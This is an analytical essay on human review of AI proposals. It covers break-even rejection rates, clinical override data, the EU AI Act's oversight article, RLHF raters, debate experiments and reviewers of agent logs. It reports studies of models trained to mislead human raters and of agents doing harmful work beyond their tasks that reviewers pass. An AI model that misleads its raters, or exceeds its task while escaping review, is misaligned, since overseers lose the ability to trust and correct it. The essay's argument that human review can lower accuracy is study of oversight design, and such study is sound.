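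Alex won after rejecting honest advice at least twice. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move. One of the liars warned that the queen might get trapped and that the recommendation was probably a plot. Alex believed the liar and played something else. The liar had made up the danger, but later analysis showed it was real, so Alex was right to reject the honest advice.

On move 30, the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that would have given up some material for a simpler, winning endgame. Alex declined it because it looked like a trick. This did no harm, since Alex's position was already good enough to win easily, but it shows how players can reject honest advice when dishonest advice is common. The honest adviser wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to suggest moves that looked suspicious. An adviser who avoided such moves would be easier to trust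 but less useful, because players are least likely to find surprising moves on their own.

Alex focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to evaluate a suggestion than to think of a good move. This approach worked even though Alex finished 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and ran out of time to betray it.

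In a second game, a beginner lost with advisers rated around 1900. Short of time, the beginner followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. The opponent then took the beginner's queen. The beginner had also misunderstood the notation and hadn't realised there were two liars.

The organiser never arranged a third game. One win in two games is very weak evidence about whether people can use honest advice when some of their advisers are lying. A player who wins 80% of such games would win exactly one out of two 32% of the time, and so would a player who wins only 20%. The games also differed in the players' experience and the advisers' strength, so we can't tell why one player won and the other lost. With two liars among three advisers, it was sensible to be suspicious, but doctors have much less reason to suspect software that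 their hospital tested before using it.

### Which oversight tasks resemble chess

Chess has a fixed goal and an objective score, and engines play it far better than any human. The engine also has all the information about the position that the player has. Some other tasks are similar, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, scheduling deliveries at known costs, or proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check. If an AI is much better than its overseer at such a task, the overseer's overrides will probably do more harm than good. The overseer also has less need to rely on their own judgement, because a test or proof checker can catch many bad proposals, provided it checks for the right thing.

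Chess players can see everything relevant to the position on the board, whereas people making most of the decisions in earlier sections could have outside information. Radiologists may know the patient's history, and the car-parts merchants heard from manufacturers which new parts were failing.

The goal is also often less clear than in chess. A doctor and a frail patient may disagree about whether a few more months of life are worth a painful operation, and no score can settle that. Even in chess, the position on the board doesn't always determine the best decision. In their last game of the 2005 final, Cramton and Stephen accepted a draw although Fritz rated their position slightly better, because a draw was enough to win the match, which Fritz's rating didn't take into account.

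A bad chess move also loses at most one game, so chess results can't show when it is worth rejecting many good proposals to stop one that would do lasting damage.

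## The argument that human review improves AI proposals

Many organisations let an AI propose actions and have a person pass the good ones and stop the bad ones, an arrangement known as a human filter. People usually defend it on the grounds that the person will catch some of the AI's errors and so improve the results. That argument needs five premises:

1. The AI makes errors.
2. Overseers catch a useful share of them.
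3. Overseers pass nearly all of the correct proposals.
4. A wrongly rejected proposal costs little.
5. Whatever replaces a rejected proposal is no worse.

Nobody disputes that AI makes errors. But overseers make errors too, so everything depends on the other four.

### The break-even rate

The arithmetic is simplest when a question has only two possible answers, because rejecting a wrong answer then gives the right one, and rejecting a right answer gives the wrong one. Let p be the AI's accuracy, u the share of correct proposals that the overseer rejects, and c the share of wrong proposals that she catches. Then:

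accuracy after review = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)c

The first term counts the correct proposals she passes and the second counts the errors she catches. Without her, accuracy would be p, so review helps only if:

u < c(1 − p)/p

In the opening example of 100 proposals, p is 90%, u is 10% and c is 50%. If each proposal answered a yes-or-no question, the overseer's review would lower accuracy from 90% to 86%, because nine of her 14 rejections were mistaken. To avoid lowering accuracy, she could reject at most 5.6% of the correct proposals.

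The limit shrinks quickly as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Break-even u if she catches half of the errors | Break-even u if she catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

When an AI is 99% accurate and an overseer catches half of its errors, review makes the results worse if the overseer rejects more than about one in 200 correct proposals. Very few reviewers of any kind are consistent enough to stay below that rate.

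She could accept more proposals. In the earlier signal detection model, if her discrimination were unchanged and she used the most accurate threshold, she would reject only about 1% of the correct proposals and catch 14% of the wrong ones. This would raise accuracy from 90% to about 90.6%. With a 99% accurate AI, her best threshold would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point. She would approve almost everything, and accuracy would be little reason to employ her.

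### How often clinicians catch errors and reject correct advice

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, published counts from seven clinical datasets that allow a direct test of the formula. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. These percentages follow from the counts:

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Errors caught (c) | Correct advice rejected (u) | Break-even u | After review |
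|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 80% | 76% | 66% | 20% | 16% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 70% | 59% | 29% | 17% | 12% | 66% |
| Bleeding potential, bowel videos | 83% | 73% | 49% | 16% | 10% | 78% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 63% | 10% | 16% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 42% | 5% | 16% | 80% |
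| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 86% | 11% | 25% | 88% |

These results support fairly well the premise that overseers catch a useful share of errors, since even the worst group caught 29%. They give less support to the premise that overseers pass nearly all correct proposals. In the top four rows, the clinicians rejected so much correct advice that the AI would have been more accurate without them.

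The radiologists reading knee scans caught 66% of the AI's errors, while the endoscopists judging colorectal lesions caught 42%. But the radiologists also rejected nearly four times as large a share of the correct advice, so their review lowered accuracy while the endoscopists' review raised it.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation well, because clinicians seem to have overridden the AI too often and in the wrong cases. In one of the four, when the AI was right and the radiologists had started out wrong, the radiologists kept their wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases (84%). In the other three, clinicians did so 59–66% of the time.

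Five of the seven datasets used a simulated AI, whose errors may have been easier or harder to notice than a real system's. Review raised accuracy in both datasets with a real AI, but in both, clinicians working alone were already slightly better than the AI.

### Conditions for beating both the human and the AI

Campagner and colleagues also prove when a human and an AI together will be more accurate than either alone, which they call synergy and others call complementarity. Their simplest result assumes that when the human and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The final decision can then differ from the AI's answer only when the person overrides it. So the pair is more accurate than the AI exactly when overrides are right more often than wrong, a condition they call Human Correction. By the same reasoning, the pair is more accurate than the person exactly when the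 person's switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong, which they call Algorithmic Correction. Given the assumption about agreement, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

Human Correction is equivalent to the break-even rule. Both require the share of all cases in which the reviewer catches an error, c(1 − p), to be larger than the share in which she rejects a correct proposal, pu.

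If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough by itself. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 30 yes-or-no cases, with the AI right in 20 and the reviewer right in 10. She overrides the AI in 13 cases and is right in eight of them. She switches to the AI's answer in the other 17, and 15 of those switches must be right. Her overrides add three correct answers compared with using the AI alone, and her switches add 13 compared with working alone. An organisation whose AI outperforms its staff therefore needs to know only whether their overrides are right more than half the time.

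The theory also shows that review can be useful even when under-reliance is heavy. In the ulcerative colitis dataset, clinicians rejected correct advice in 345 of the 519 cases where it could have corrected them. They could have done much better, but they were still more accurate than the AI alone because they also kept 494 right answers when the AI contradicted them.

The assumption about agreement does not hold for the spinal X-rays. When doctors initially agreed with the AI, they changed 16 correct answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of six. When they initially disagreed with it, their good overrides outnumbered their bad ones by 36, which far more than offset that loss.

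### Results across many experiments

These seven datasets fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experimental studies. On average, humans and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance when humans were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better.

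Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

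The first of these results shows that the AI helped the person, which doesn't mean that the person's review improved the AI's proposals. Suppose a doctor scores 70% alone and 80% with an AI that scores 90% alone. The AI improved the doctor's diagnoses, but the two together are still less accurate than the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes how results of this kind contradict the "fundamental theorem of informatics", an old assumption that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone.

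The averages may not hold in a particular workplace. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a score for the AI working alone, and those results vary enormously. The experiments also cover ways of working together other than approving or rejecting proposals, such as joint writing. Choosing the better of two scores after the fact also slightly inflates the benchmark, because the higher score is partly due to luck. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

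### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting a wrong proposal usually doesn't produce a right one. A doctor who rejects a treatment plan has to write another, which may also be wrong.

Suppose the 100 proposals are treatment plans and the overseer writes a replacement for each of the 14 she rejects. She passed 81 correct plans, so she needs at least nine correct replacements (64%) to match the AI's 90. If she gets 60% right, final accuracy is 89.4%, slightly worse than without her. Even 60% could be optimistic, because the AI got some of these cases wrong, and they may be hard for her too.

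An overseer who rejects an AI's proposal and does nothing is still replacing it with another choice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and the patient comes to harm if the AI was right.

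Mistaken rejections also add up when an AI carries out a long task. If an overseer rejects 10% of correct steps, and her decisions are independent, the chance that she leaves a correct 20-step plan untouched is 0.9 to the power 20, or 12%. To leave 90% of such plans untouched, she would have to reject only about 0.5% of correct steps. (Real rejections probably cluster, since an overseer who distrusts one step may look harder at the next. That would leave more plans untouched and damage the others more.)

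The harm done by mistaken rejections depends on what follows them. Suppose an AI gets 99% of steps right and its overseer wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. Each 20-step plan will then contain about two mistaken rejections. If each takes ten minutes of discussion before the overseer lets the step go ahead, the plan finishes about 20 minutes late. The harm is much greater if each mistaken rejection replaces a right step with a wrong one. The AI alone would complete 82% of its plans without an error, but with the overseer only 11% would be free of errors, even if the overseer corrected half of the AI's wrong steps.

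### Why a safety veto can still be worth having

Accuracy weights every mistake equally. Suppose that rejecting a good proposal does one unit of harm and accepting a bad one does 100, as it might if a bad one could wipe a company's records. Without review, the ten bad proposals in the original example would do 1,000 units of harm. With review, the overseer accepts five bad ones and rejects nine good ones, for a total of 509. Her review lowers accuracy from 90% to 86% but roughly halves the harm. It reduces total harm whenever accepting a bad proposal does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

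But rejecting all 100 proposals would cost only 90. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and its errors are this bad, the company would be better off not using it for this work. The comparison changes with the AI's accuracy, if the overseer still rejects 10% of correct proposals and catches half of the wrong ones:

| AI accuracy | Cost without review | Cost with review | Cost of rejecting everything |
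|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 509 | 90 |
| 99% | 100 | 60 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 15 | 100 |

Her review is the best of the three options only in the middle row. With a 99.9% accurate AI, her review would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad proposal did more than about 200 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

An overseer can also reserve her veto for proposals that could do lasting damage. If only five of the 100 proposals could, then at the same error rate she would wrongly reject about 0.5 good proposals on average instead of nine. She doesn't need to be better than the AI at the work to catch a harmful proposal. An engineer who couldn't have written a database migration may still notice that it deletes the backups.

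So a veto can still be justified even when the overseer makes the AI's decisions less accurate, but only under two conditions that people often take for granted. First, she has to catch the dangerous errors in particular. A good record on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that she will, because a dangerous change could be buried in a thousand lines of code. Second, refusing has to be reasonably safe. It usually is when the AI proposes deleting something, since the company can still delete it tomorrow. But refusing could be the more dangerous mistake when the AI proposes giving oxygen to a child who needs it.

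### Should doctors still correct medical AI?

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla arguing against human review of AI in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having humans correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps much, medical work by 2030.

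Much of their evidence compares AI with doctors working alone. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In another, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The o3 result illustrates why AI errors alone don't justify review. The model's first diagnosis was wrong in 40% of cases, but a doctor who replaced it with her own would usually have been wrong too.

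The essay then claims that doctors make the AI worse, based on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone, which suggests that doctors add nothing, a weaker claim than that they do harm. The essay's explanations for harm are that doctors distrust algorithms and that they may lose their skills as they rely on AI more. It also draws an analogy with chess, but there is little direct evidence that human partners lower engines' scores.

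The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that in a few recent studies doctors matched or beat the AI, for instance on patients with unusual features. Two of its authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI.

Some of the replies accept much of this. The physician Vinay Prasad calls its central claim "absolutely possible". Robert Wachter, another physician, agrees that when AI gets "a curated set of facts" it will often outperform doctors, who may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that doctors do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value the rest. He compares them to doormen, who do more than open doors. He also cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case to it than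 when it read a prepared summary.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, so a patient's "worst headache" could reach the AI as a bad headache. They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment before a doctor with access to its recommendations saw the patient. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's.

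That study is much more relevant to the question than a test on written cases, because the AI had to gather the facts itself. But it doesn't show that the doctors rejected better advice. Some may never have read the advice, which would call for a different remedy.

Other replies defend doctors' authority for reasons other than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that humans must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, likewise insists that "physicians have to be in the loop".

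If accountability is what matters, a patient might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate decision in exchange for a person who will answer for it. But somebody should then measure the loss of accuracy, and the argument holds even if the doctor rarely changes the AI's proposals. Toro-Tobon and colleagues worry that "clinician in the loop" also shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a dependable failsafe.

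*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* argues for caution, based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. In the Penda Health trial, better treatment plans didn't clearly improve patients' recovery. This makes it harder to be confident that removing doctors would help patients, but keeping them also requires evidence of benefit to patients.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice, and some safety components of products.

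The text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, its term for over-reliance. The article doesn't mention under-reliance. The closest it comes is requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's "capacities and limitations" and interpret its output correctly, since an overseer who did both would know when the AI was usually right.

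Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They think this suggests that the Act treats wrongly rejecting an AI's recommendation as less of a problem than wrongly following it, possibly because legislators wanted to protect human autonomy even if that meant some human error. They warn that companies may respond by designing systems that encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations. The resulting errors would harm the organisation using the system and could violate the rights of the people it makes decisions about.

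Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it makes more sense as a safety veto than as a way to improve accuracy. For example, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

Suppose both people are like the overseer in the original example, and judge independently. Together they would reject 19% of correct identifications, up from 10% with one reviewer, and accept only 25% of wrong ones, down from 50%. If the system is right 90% of the time, adding the second reviewer lowers accuracy from 86% to 80%. But if acting on a wrong identification is 100 times as harmful as missing a correct one, the second reviewer cuts the total harm per 100 identifications nearly in half, from 509 to 267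 units, where missing a correct one counts as 1 unit. The loss of accuracy seems worth accepting when acting on a wrong identification means arresting the wrong person.

It is less obviously sensible for the other uses the Act covers, because overriding the AI isn't always the cautious choice. An official who overrides a correct recommendation to grant asylum may send a refugee back into danger. But the official would do good by overriding a mistaken recommendation to refuse asylum. A warning only about automation bias doesn't help the official distinguish between these cases.

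None of this is binding yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and asylum apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The standards could then cover under-reliance without a change to the law.

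## Human raters and judges in the training and oversight of AI models

AI developers rely on people to judge a model's output long before a hospital or a court uses the model. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give answers like the ones they rated highly. When raters can't assess an answer alone, the developer can give them AI help, such as a fact-checking assistant or a second model that argues the other side. Researchers call this scalable oversight. When a model works as an agent, for instance by changing a company's code, a person may have to approve its actions.

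### What a mistaken rejection teaches a model

A rater who rejects a correct answer can affect every later answer of the same kind, whereas a doctor who rejects correct advice usually affects one patient.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

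Suppose a model solves a certain type of maths problem in two ways. One solution is correct but uses an unfamiliar method. The other looks like a textbook solution but contains an error. Raters prefer the wrong one 70% of the time. In the usual formula, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other:

score gap = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The main model then learns to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In theory, training ends with:

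new odds of the wrong solution = original odds × exp(score gap / penalty strength)

If the model started out giving both solutions equally often and the penalty strength is 0.2, the trained model gives the wrong solution about 69 times for every time it gives the right one. Raters who were wrong 70% of the time have produced a model that is wrong almost 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but it tends to exaggerate raters' preferences.

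The exaggeration can also help the developer. If raters had chosen the correct solution 70% of the time, the odds would be 69 to 1 in favour of that solution, even though raters rejected it in 30% of comparisons. Scattered mistakes therefore do fairly little harm. The harm is greater when most raters reject the same kind of correct answer, and hiring more raters like them won't fix that.

When raters reject a correct but unfamiliar solution, the mistake is also hard to notice afterwards. Once the model has stopped giving that solution, raters no longer see it to reject it, so their ratings and their agreement with the model both go up.

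Some evidence suggests that training exploits raters' weaknesses, though it concerns raters accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. They made more mistakes after the model had been trained on human feedback, and in particular accepted more wrong answers. This result doesn't show how many correct answers a model stops giving because of such training.

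Developers can replace human raters with AI ones, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both as unreliable. It also describes human ratings as expensive and notes that machine ratings can be brittle or exploitable.

### How often raters mark correct answers wrong

Few studies have directly measured this error in human raters, and the clearest figure concerns an automatic checker. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that the checker had marked wrong and found that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The most common causes of these errors were differences in language, formatting and notation. The paper reports that reducing them improves training.

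The 38.5% is a share of the program's rejections, not of all correct answers. If the program had also accepted 400,000 correct answers, for example, it would have rejected 18% of all the correct ones. A human rater would overlook most formatting differences but might reject answers for other reasons, so neither percentage is a good guide to how often people reject correct ones.

In a scalable oversight experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered alone, questioned a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time.

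In the published counts, people ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases (about 38%) where the chatbot's answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were wrong in about 18% of the cases where it was right, above the break-even rate of 12.5%. These figures are rough because the researchers recorded the chatbot's answers beforehand, and it sometimes changed its answer in conversation. In 20 of the 72 cases, it ended up supporting the correct answer.

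More time didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were right 73–74% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI whose answers they were checking. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. They conclude that part of the advantage probably came from people knowing things the model didn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

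### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured both errors in a task that developers need people to do. They asked people to judge whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and specially trained raters had supplied the correct verdicts.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for one rater working alone.

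The main experiments concern the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of those. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output:

| What raters saw | Wrong when the AI's verdict was right | Wrong when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 29% | 39% |
| Search results and quotations | 21% | 36% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 14% | about 55% |

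(The 55% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Seeing the AI's full output halved how often raters rejected the AI when it was right, but they accepted it much more often when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly change. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and no more when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. In signal detection terms, the quotations improved discrimination, with d′ rising from about 0.9 to 1.2, while the full output mostly made raters more willing to agree with the AI.

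The raters who saw only quotations never saw the AI's verdict, so they weren't strictly rejecting it when they got a sentence wrong. They had most of the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. Either way, a developer collecting ratings gets a wrong rating.

Two other kinds of help had no measurable effect on either error. One was search results without selected quotations. The other was a debate format, in which raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The debate format had at least twice as much text as any other version, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored it.

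A bonus for accuracy didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Practice changed the results more. In a later round, raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. This makes sense, since better raters make fewer errors that the AI could correct, and when they copy its mistakes, they more often give up a correct answer. A developer who tested the assistant only once, on beginners, would have misjudged how it affects experienced raters.

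Human raters still improved on the AI's accuracy: 91.3% of the verdicts were right when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters with quotations decided the rest.

### Showing people two possible answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains on a much wider range of questions, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science and long reading passages. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 69% of the questions in the main test, compared with 50% for a majority vote of people working alone.

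On 122 questions where the AI was among its least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Difference | 17.4 points | 5.3 points (could be chance) |

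Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, because people improved significantly only when the AI was right. They also found that 61% of people adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong. But people with AI help did no worse on those questions than people without it. They would have done worse if the wrong suggestions had led them to abandon correct answers. They may have failed to improve because the AI gave them nothing useful to copy.

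The table shows under-reliance just as clearly. When the AI was right, people who could see its two best answers still got the question wrong 39% of the time. They adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time but answered correctly only 61% of the time, so some of them apparently picked the wrong suggestion.

The researchers read the questions to learn why people missed correct suggestions. On long reading passages, people seemed to have formed a firm opinion from their first reading. On some science and logic questions, the correct answer was often the AI's second suggestion, and people seemed to favour the first. Suggestions worked best when they made an answer easy to check, such as by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. These explanations come from reading a few dozen questions, and the researchers didn't test them separately.

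On the 122 questions that were hardest for the AI, people with the suggestions answered 38.3% correctly and the AI answered 37.7%. The help made people only about as accurate as the AI, which is a small benefit for the effort.

### Judging a debate

Debate is the best-known proposal for helping people judge answers they can't assess on their own. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in the hope that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

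In a debate, a judge who rejects the correct side also accepts the wrong one, so a single figure covers both errors. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In consultancy, rejecting a correct adviser and accepting a wrong one are separate errors.

The early debate experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges rejected the correct side in 16% of debates between people and gave the wrong answer in 26% of consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the error rates were 22% and 20%, so debate showed no advantage.

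In the consultancies with GPT-4, judges were wrong 26% of the time when the AI argued for the correct answer, but only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, so judges could tell when it was dishonest, but had no equally clear sign when it was honest and were always left with some doubt. There were only 76 consultancies, so the difference could easily be chance. But it illustrates a general difficulty with honest advice, which is that a judge who finds no lies still doesn't know that the adviser is right.

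Human judges sometimes reject correct advice partly because the adviser argues for it poorly. When judges got debates between people wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases. The judge had missed a clear argument in 38% and had stopped after one round in 25%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported better results with AI debaters, with judges wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The most common cause of mistakes in those debates was again a weak argument for the correct answer.

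Judges in the story experiments had almost no opinion before the debate, so they had no initial answer to stick to. Two newer experiments used judges who already had an opinion before the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, but fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy, in which the AI argued for a randomly chosen side.

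*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, used claims about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flight in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds. Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them with other people or with AIs. Including their answers from before the discussion brings the total to 324 judges.

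Both papers report enough detail to work out how many judges rejected a correct argument that contradicted them:

| | Started wrong and stayed wrong | Started right and switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, one AI adviser who disagreed with the judge | 9 of 40 (23%) | 46 of 76 (61%) |
| COVID-19, debate | 47 of 83 (57%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Science and technology, debate | 109 of 167 (65%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

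The COVID-19 rows cover only judges with mainstream views, for whom the paper gives the fullest figures. Sceptical judges were somewhat more likely than mainstream ones to resist a single adviser, whether the adviser was right or wrong.

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, mainly by keeping judges who were already right from switching to the wrong answer. Most judges who started out wrong still rejected the correct side. This would be expected if people favour their own answers, because one AI in a debate always argues for what the judge already believes.

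In the COVID-19 experiment, a lone adviser was as likely to be assigned the wrong side as the right one, so resisting it was often wise. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with the judge. At the rates in the table, the judge would end up right in 70% of those disagreements after hearing only the AI, but in 52% after a debate. The two methods would work equally well if the AI were right in about 58% of disagreements. This calculation assumes that judges would respond to a more reliable adviser in the same way, and it is based on small samples. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows whether the AI is reliable, which is the situation debate's inventors had in mind.

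Discussing a debate in small groups didn't make judges more accurate either. In a study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy stayed at 62–63% after discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Without discussion, majority votes by groups of three were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43% before it.

### Agents and code: rejected or never read

Reviewers sometimes err towards accepting an AI agent's work. In one task of Xu and colleagues' experiment, people read records of an agent's work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The majority vote was right on 42% of the records. About two thirds of the records in the full set showed an agent doing something harmful that its task didn't call for, so the reviewers must have passed a lot of bad work. They would have done much better by calling every record suspicious.

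A company can also lose good code changes because the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose AI agents propose 120 changes a week, of which 108 are good. At half an hour each, the only reviewer gets through 80 in a 40-hour week, including 72 good ones. She wrongly rejects 10% of the 72, or about seven, and never reads the other 36 good changes.

If she read faster, at 15 minutes per change, she would get through all 120. Even if this doubled her rate of mistaken rejections to 20%, she would lose about 22 good changes a week instead of 43. But if she also caught only a third of the bad changes instead of half, she would approve eight a week instead of four. Reading faster would then be worth it only if approving a bad change did less than about five times as much harm as losing a good one.

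A similar backlog can build up when an AI searches software for security flaws and reports them to the software's maintainers. A maintainer may dismiss a correct report as a false alarm, accept it but have no time to write the fix, or never open it. The flaw remains in all three cases, but only the first is a rejection of correct advice, so a large number of unfixed flaws is weak evidence that maintainers distrust AI. Wrongly dismissed flaws may last longest, because people have little reason to reopen a report that a colleague has dismissed. Testing a random sample of the dismissed reports would show how many described real flaws.

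These distinctions matter more if a developer uses reviewers' decisions to train the next model. In the example with 120 changes, the reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of the good changes she read. If the developer counted unread changes as rejected, the training data would label 43 of the 108 good changes, or 40%, as failures, and the model would learn to avoid good work that nobody had read.

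## Oversight designs that lose less good advice

An organisation can lose less good advice by encouraging its overseers to accept more advice overall, for instance by letting them adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly. But they will then accept more wrong advice too, so this improves results only if the AI is usually right when it and the overseer disagree. Making overseers better at telling good advice from bad would avoid that trade-off, but it seems to be much harder to achieve. An organisation can also stop asking overseers about cases in which their judgement makes the results worse.

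### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

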